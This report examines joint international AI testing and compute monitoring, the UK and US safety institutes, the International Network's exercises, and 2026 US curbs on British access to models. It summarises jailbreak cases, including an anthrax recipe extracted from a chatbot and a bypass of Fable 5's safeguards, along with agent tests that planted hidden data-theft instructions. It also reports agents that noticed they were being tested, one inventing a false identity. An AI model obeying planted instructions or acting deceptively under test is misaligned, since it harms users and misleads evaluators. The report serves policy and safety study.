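# Joint international facilities for AI testing and compute monitoring, and the politics of creating them

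## What a joint facility would do, and who controls what it needs

A joint international facility for artificial intelligence is a lasting body, site or shared system through which two or more states jointly test frontier models or monitor the computing power used to build them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, known in the field as laboratories, develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, allied governments have repeatedly proposed such facilities. Most of the proposals have led to something narrower or later than their sponsors wanted, or have been refused, often because the United States preferred to act first or alone.

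Testing here means examining a model for dangerous capabilities, such as useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, the training and filters that should make the model refuse dangerous requests. Pre-deployment testing happens before the public release. "Compute" is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Monitoring it means checking where the chips are, how many there are and what kind of work they do. A government can learn about one existing model by testing it, whereas monitoring can reveal that somebody may be building a new model but gives little idea of what that model will be able to do.

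When Britain founded its testing body in 2023, it explained why governments should test AI even though companies test their own products. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons: developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The need for that knowledge also makes joint testing awkward, since a government that contributes it has to let its partners see some of it.

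### Four levels of cooperation

States can cooperate on testing without founding anything, and proposals are often vague about how much they ask for. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Sharing methods. Governments exchange test questions, software and scoring rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.
2. Running the same test separately. Each government applies an agreed test to a model that it can already reach, and they compare how the scores came out.
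3. Sharing results. One government passes to another what it found in a particular model, perhaps one that the public has not seen yet.
4. Operating one common body, with its own staff, budget and premises, and with access to models in its own name.

The common body is a joint facility in the full sense. A permanent shared system for exchanging results would come close.

Of these, sharing methods would reveal the fewest secrets. In *Time to Act*, two American researchers, Wallin and Reddie (2023), argued that a technique for checking an AI system can be separated from the engineering that makes the system good. Companies already behave as if this were true, readily publishing safety research while guarding their training data and the structure of their models. In this view, rival states could agree on how to test AI systems without revealing how they build them. The argument works well for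 general methods but less well for tests of weapons knowledge, where the list of questions and correct answers is itself dangerous. Governments have the most to contribute to those tests.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Britain and the United States already have a memorandum that covers the sharing of research and model testing. A joint body would be a much bigger undertaking. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a purely American centre with its own high-security computers, and estimates that it would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A body owned by several states would presumably need the same funding and computers, plus rules on which countries' officials may enter which rooms.

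The usual model for compute monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Wallin and Reddie shared some of the scepticism about an "IAEA for compute". They preferred an institution with universal membership that does not divide its members into haves and have-nots from the outset. Countries are already divided that way in compute, as later figures show.

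### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A test begins with an agreement between the government and the laboratory. In Britain and the United States the agreement is voluntary, and it sets out which models the testers see, for how long before release, and who may read the findings. Even at this stage, a foreign government learns that a new model exists and roughly when it will go on sale, which the company would rather keep quiet.

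A joint facility would also need access to models, and the form of access affects both what testers can learn and how risky the testing is. Through a public interface, testers send questions to a model on the company's own servers and read the answers, as a customer would. A foreign government would learn little beyond what it could learn after the model's release, though it would learn it earlier. A version with weaker safeguards, or none, answers questions the public version would refuse, so testers can measure what the model is able to do as well as how often it refuses. But it also gives them, for the duration of the test, a tool that the company considers too dangerous to sell in that state.

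The third possible form of access is a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the company's help, remove the remaining safeguards, train it further and keep it. A company that sends weights abroad relies on another state's computer security to protect its main asset, and its home government may regard the weights as a strategic good.

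Testing can also expose a government's secrets to the company. When a model runs on the company's servers, every question a tester types passes through them, so a government that asks about nerve agents reveals what it knows and fears to the company, and possibly to the company's home state. The government can avoid this by testing on its own secure machines, but then the company has to let the model be copied onto them. A good part of the politics of joint testing is about whether the government or the company gives way.

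*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a test its reporter watched, in which four British government experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to break the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot enough to get hacking tips. The institute also tests models' skill, for example by giving them a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

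How much a test finds depends on how much computing the testers can pay for. The British institute said in a briefing that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), an article by the regulatory news service MLex.

A foreign government could learn, above all, working methods of attack from the test. A technique that defeats a model's safeguards stays useful until the company repairs them, and Wallin and Reddie noted that AI systems are similar enough for one weakness to be exploitable across several. A model that is good at hacking may also find zero-days, which are flaws in ordinary software that nobody has yet reported. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the head of a testing company who puts the price of a single zero-day at $50,000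 to $100,000, with Russia and North Korea among the bidders. Early access to such a model is therefore useful to intelligence services, including friendly ones.

After the test, the government reports to the company in confidence. The British institute publishes part of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies. A full report sets out in one place what a model can do and where its defences fail, and each additional government that receives it is one more place from which it can leak. Sharing can also leave an ally knowing more about an American model than parts of the American government do. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 and withheld it from the public. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The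 institute released its findings within six days. The American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

The laboratory decides whether to release a model. Companies often act on testers' warnings. The leader of the British team told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and then report back. A foreign government can judge how seriously a company takes a warning by whether and how it fixes the problem. But the company does not have to delay the release, and a test that starts shortly beforehand leaves little time for fixes. Some evaluators quoted by Axios therefore want outside testing during training. This would give them earlier warning, but it would also bring them much closer to the methods that laboratories guard most carefully.

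It is not entirely clear how much the British testers already learn about how companies develop their models. Their institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both can be true if companies discuss their safety procedures but don't disclose how they train their models.

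### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Pay for staff below the senior leadership is capped at £145,000, which is very low for an AI researcher, though high for a British civil servant.

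The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Institute for Progress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused it on national security risks and foreign AI in June 2025, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had changed its name again, to CAISSI, had no permanent head and was not regularly publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

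CAISI has no statute of its own. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The Institute for Progress put the need at $84 million, and calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's effort as a share of the government budget.

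Comparisons of the two budgets differ because only some include a loan to CAISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as in each of the two previous years. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for the year to about $15 million. The British institute's £66 million is roughly $88 million at the spring 2026 exchange rate. Transformer counts the loan and finds that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves the loan out and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British.

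Despite its funding, Britain's institute has no legal power, and neither does CAISI. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Both institutes depend on agreements that companies may decline to renew.

CAISI has signed more of these agreements than its size would suggest. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated the terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions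 with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the American government may take part. NIST named no allied government as a participant.

The count of 40 is CAISI's own, and the depth of the work it covers is unknown. The British tests may go further. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Britain would bring proven skill to a joint facility, but almost all the models it would work on come from US companies.

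### Where the chips and the laboratories are

The best current figures on compute come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by Epoch AI, an independent research group. On 27 October 2026, Epoch published an estimate based on customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The American share has grown from 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures.

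Compute monitoring depends heavily on the United States and China. If every other state opened all its data centres to a common inspectorate, the inspectors would see less than a fifth of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the old supercomputing powers of Britain, Germany and Japan as playing a marginal role in AI supercomputing.

Control also depends on who uses and owns the chips. According to the same paper, customers can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services, so companies from one country can use chips in another. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A European state can send inspectors into an American-owned data centre on its soil, but it needs the owner's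 help to learn what the chips are doing.

An important part of the supply chain lies outside the United States, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC's records could support a count of chips at the point of manufacture, before they are distributed. Counting chips only at the largest data centres would miss most of them. Epoch's list of more than 60 very large data centres, in operation or under construction in July 2026, accounts for roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*.

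Nobody keeps an equally precise count of leading laboratories, because the number depends on how one defines "leading". Training compute is a fair substitute. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in it. The five companies that have signed with CAISI are all American-owned, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

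### How a proposal fails

Because control of models and chips is so concentrated, a joint facility needs the consent of a dominant partner, the state that controls most of what the facility would use. Middle powers such as Britain, France, Canada and Japan can offer money and expertise but do not have the leading laboratories. A facility can lack the dominant partner's consent in several ways, which have different consequences.

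The dominant partner can refuse openly, in which case the others know that they must go ahead without it or stop. Delay does similar damage without an open refusal. The partners agree in principle and set up a working group, but they fix no date. Because companies release new AI models every few months, a facility delayed by a year may open with tests for systems that nobody uses any longer.

A diluted proposal still produces something, but less than its sponsors asked for. The four levels of cooperation give a rough measure of the loss. Governments that set out to create a common body and end up only exchanging test methods have dropped three levels. Some dilution is sensible, since a modest arrangement that works may grow. Dilution becomes a failure when it removes what gave the facility its purpose, usually early access to models.

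In a case of exclusion, the facility is created, but its members keep out some states that wanted to join or give them only summaries. The members may have good security reasons for this. The excluded states are still affected by the models and have to rely on others' judgment of how safe the models are.

A joint facility can lose access to models even after it has hired its staff and signed an agreement. A laboratory can decline to send its next model, or its home government can ask or order it not to. The order need not be aimed at testers. In 2026, for example, the American administration placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which restrict who may use the models abroad for any purpose. Outsiders may be slow to notice a loss of access because the terms are rarely public. In May 2026, the month in which CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce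 Department removed the section of its website that described them, and Transformer found no explanation for the removal.

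## Joint tests by national institutes, 2024 to 2026

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, when their countries' institutes were about five months old. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the partners intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". They also meant to share information across all their work, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

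Both qualifications mattered. Anybody can test a public model, so the promised exercise needed no company's permission. The reference to contracts meant that a laboratory could show a model to one institute and forbid that institute to share the results with the other. The two institutes went beyond the promise in late 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release, though this was still an arrangement between two governments and a company.

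### From two countries to ten members

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced their ambition to build a wider network. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their steps "may include" the joint creation of tests, "shared technical resources" and the sharing of information about models. These activities could form the basis of a joint facility, but the signatories did not commit to any of them.

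The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the founding members. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American government announced in September that Kenya would be the last founding member instead.

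The members described the Network as a forum for technical experts. They agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting results, and including more countries. Access to unreleased models was not among these priorities. On the day of the launch, the US administration, which had founded the Network, gave the most sensitive testing to a separate American taskforce. The taskforce was to test models for nuclear, biological and cyber risks, according to NIST's fact sheet on the event. Its members came from American departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency.

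### One mathematics test, three scores

In the weeks before the meeting, the Network ran a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. It published the results as *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The institutes acknowledged that good models already got nearly all of them right. An easy test was enough because the institutes wanted to find out how to run a test together.

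All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before it answered. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought that Singapore had tested a weaker model.

The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers and found two causes. The first was the token limit, which caps the length of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that reasons step by step can reach the limit before it gives the final number, and its answer is then marked wrong even if the reasoning was good. The second was output parsing. A program extracts the final number from the model's text, and it misses a correct answer if it searches in the wrong place or is written for a different format.

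After the teams corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so roughly three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the way Singapore ran the test. The scores still did not fully agree, because the error margins for the British and American scores do not overlap.

This is a strong argument for common methods. If two allies restricted any model that scored above a certain level on a test of hacking skill, a six-point gap between their results could lead them to opposite decisions about the same model, and neither would know that a software setting had caused it. Agreed settings would prevent that. Having more than one tester also helps, since Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9% if nobody else had run the test.

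But the repair depended on freely exchanging code and transcripts, which is easy when the test uses school mathematics and a public model. Transcripts of a test about nerve agents would be secret, and a company might not want governments to share transcripts from its unreleased model with each other.

The pilot teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, and debugging could not remove the difference. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that checks whether a model makes things up by including questions the text does not answer. The American team, which asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining its instructions, got 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The teams had varied the instructions on purpose, and none of the three scores is the correct one.

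How hard testers should try to get the best performance from a model depends on what they want to know. Attackers will refine their instructions, so a government worried about misuse should want something like the American figure. A government interested in what ordinary users will see may prefer the British one. Allies have to agree on how hard to try before shared software can help them.

### Ten languages

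In the pilot, the American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers. They followed up on this in their next exercise, which they presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

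The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks to make a model ignore its rules). Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked its grades.

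The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but does not identify which did worse. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language.

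The results about the AI grader are probably more useful than those about the models. Human graders disagreed with it on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Typically, a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute without Japanese or Telugu speakers could not have discovered this alone.

The institutes admitted that the exercise had weaknesses. They based the results on one run per language, and few people checked each one. Canada's institute had translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts pointless.

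A small later test suggests that the language gap persists in at least one model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to none of 75 prompts in English and to 35 of 375 prompts in five other languages. However, an AI grader labelled all of these answers, so the doubt that the Network's exercise raised about AI graders applies to these figures too.

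Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. The testers gave Mistral Large 40 hacking tasks from a public set called Cybench and 13,000 prompts from a set that France had developed for internal use, and ran each ten times. They had agreed on their settings beforehand and all used Inspect, the British testing software. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that this saved time compared with the pilot, but they did not measure how much.

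### AI agents

In July 2025, the Network published an exercise on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

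The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The testers also counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless task and, in some cases, when it could not use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The low pass rates therefore partly reflect a lack of skill rather than unsafe behaviour, and a more skilful agent might be safer or more dangerous. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity for a social security application and described what it was doing as an exercise.

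The AI graders did worse than in the language exercise. People disagreed with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Britain again led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The testers gave two open models 119 practice tasks and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. The choice of test mattered most, and one model did worse when its output was more random. Doubling the models' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped. Governments can learn from findings like these which settings they need to agree on and which they can leave to each tester. The findings may not last, however, since stronger models may make better use of a larger budget.

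One of the two agents in Singapore's tests was a closed model, whose developer does not release the weights. Seah and colleagues do not name the model or mention early access to it. No published report on the exercises describes a test of an unreleased model.

### The new name and the American role

The American contribution shrank quickly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The United States helped lead the pilot. In the language exercise, which the Network published three weeks after Donald Trump took office, it contributed only to the analysis of the hacking tests. It took no part in the exercise on agents, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written.

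The United States stayed in the Network, though. Its representatives attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore and Britain published the findings on agents at the same time.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The British government attributed the change of name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

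Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. In 2026 NIST also dropped the word from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that works with it on AI, a change FedScoop described as part of a trend. The Network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member, but the British announcement does not give this as a reason.

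The membership has not changed since the founding. All ten members still appeared in the list that Britain's institute published after the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. How much they have contributed varies a great deal, as Adan and colleagues' count shows:

| Member | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
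| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The count may be too low for some members, since the report on the pilot names only its three leaders.

By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise after the one on agents. The Network has turned to written guidance instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in San Diego. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide beforehand what they want to find out and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.

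In Seoul, the Network presented its first guidance document, which is mainly for independent testers outside government. Its advice on settings and scoring rules would have prevented the GSM8K mix-up. Agents are to be the next focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why cooperation stopped at methods and public models

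Cooperation on methods outlasted a change of government in both founding countries, from the Conservatives to Labour in Britain and from Biden to Trump in the United States. One reason is that it demands little of the participants. They can test models that anyone can download without asking a laboratory for access, and they can explain how to set a token limit without giving away secrets. The results are useful both to governments that care about catastrophic risks and to those that mainly want other countries to adopt their technical standards. The Biden administration itself had promoted the Network partly to avoid a patchwork of national rules that might hold back innovation.

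The institutes get access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies, and an institute cannot share what its agreement requires it to keep confidential. To test these models jointly, the Network would have needed either its own agreement with each company or a clause in every national agreement that allowed sharing with the nine other members.

The companies would have had little reason to accept so many more recipients, since the members range from close US intelligence partners to countries with which the United States shares far less. Early knowledge of American models is also an advantage that Washington can grant to one ally and withhold from another. A later American request to keep new models from British testers showed that even the closest partner could not count on its access.

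The members themselves see limits to openness. Canada's institute argued in a paper for the Seoul meeting that testers should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible for publications, but if members also withhold such details from one another, they can cooperate fully only on the tests that matter least for national security.

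### Whether a network makes a common facility unnecessary

The founders wanted the Network to spare its members duplicate work. If it does, governments may ask why they should pay for a common facility as well. A network is cheap, needs no common building and can continue when its most powerful member loses interest. It also keeps several testers working independently, which is how the GSM8K error was discovered. A single facility might have published the wrong score. Governments still see a use for the Network. The Paris Call, one of the later attempts to proceed without full American support, gives it a role.

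This argument seems right for developing methods but is much weaker for warnings before a release. Even with the best common test, a country that has no agreement with the laboratory has to wait until the model is on sale. Joint exercises are also slow. For the exercise on agents, the institutes had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools before they could compare languages. Ten governments that assemble a new exercise each time could hardly match the speed of Britain's tests of Mythos, but a permanent staff with tests ready to run might.

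The Network also does little for members that cannot run tests themselves. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them and used its own rules for what counted as a failure. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the exercises either, so poverty alone does not explain why some members don't run tests. The published documents cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

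A facility with its own computers could let Kenyan testers run their own tasks, but it could also repeat the same division of labour if the richest members supplied the staff and software. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The Network could do this for public models without creating a new institution. To test unreleased models, a joint facility would need permission that the Network has never had, from the laboratories and in practice from Washington.

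## The American request to keep new models from British testers

Unlike the Network, the British institute received new models from laboratories before release. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of this testing took place before release and some after.

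In June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until Americans had examined them. The request had less legal force than the export controls, but it bears more directly on joint testing because it concerned an ally's testing institute.

### The export controls of June 2026

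Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use such models to defend computer systems. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

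Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Neither Anthropic nor later commentators mention an exemption for allied governments.

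This measure was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to one company, Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes it as a licence requirement, under which Anthropic needed the government's permission to provide either model to a "foreign person" anywhere. Reports have called the letter a directive, which is Anthropic's word for it, and an executive order. The second term is wrong, because an executive order is a formal instruction from the president to the executive branch.

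The confusion probably arose because Donald Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier. Scientific American reported that the order asked companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order also promised that this process would not become a licensing regime, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Lutnick's letter instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it.

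It is unsettled whether those powers cover the use of an AI model. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. If remote use is an export, Washington could require a licence for any foreign government's test of an American model, including at a joint facility, even when the weights stay in America.

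The letter gave no specific reason beyond national security. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, and that the letter followed within about 24 hours.

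Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tried the same exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, and it is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claims before the government acted. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Rasser says some people would call the June measure retaliation, but he thinks the government should have followed a proper procedure even if its technical case was sound.

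The controls ended in stages, and Americans regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to a set of American organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

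Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. It promised the American government expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the tests. It did not mention Britain in these promises. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

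Foreign governments complained that the ban punished America's allies. The European Commission called security a shared problem and warned against discriminating against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, objected too, warning that restricting access to American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

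### From orders to requests

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Officials insisted that such arrangements were voluntary. One told Quartz (2026) that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Quartz also reported that GPT-5.6 went first to partners the government had vetted. Two people told CNBC that by August the government was deciding who could use both companies' most restricted models (reported in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). That month, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment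 of the risk of the country losing access to the newest models.

### September 2026, by date

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to include more partners at home and abroad. UK AISI did not receive the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

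The British testers still had access to some new models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro on about 9 September that they had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. But British security officials feared that the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend. Some suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, though the Financial Times could not confirm this.

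The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was trying to arrange a meeting with the institute at about the same time. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had still not confirmed the meeting almost two months after the committee requested it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) asked for a reply by 15 September and did not mention Mythos 5.1.

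De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month, acknowledging that the institute did not have the model. He added that no organisation outside the United States had it (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, he cited Astra as proof that the institute still tested leading models before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers. Both statements can be true, but those relationships do little to secure early access if the developers have to wait for Washington.

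On 22 September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. Burnham argued on the trip that UK AISI should have a leading role in international AI safety. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries and proposed a single set of global principles for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

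Two days later Politico revealed the American request, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. In public, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies.

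None of these accounts gives a date for the request. Politico reported that Anthropic "appears" to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1, which would mean the White House had asked before 1 September. That is likely, given how closely Anthropic had been coordinating with Washington since June, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it. It is also unclear why OpenAI could give the British testers Astra at almost the same time. The Americans may have finished testing Astra by then, or the request may have come too late to affect it.

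### "Because they're American companies"

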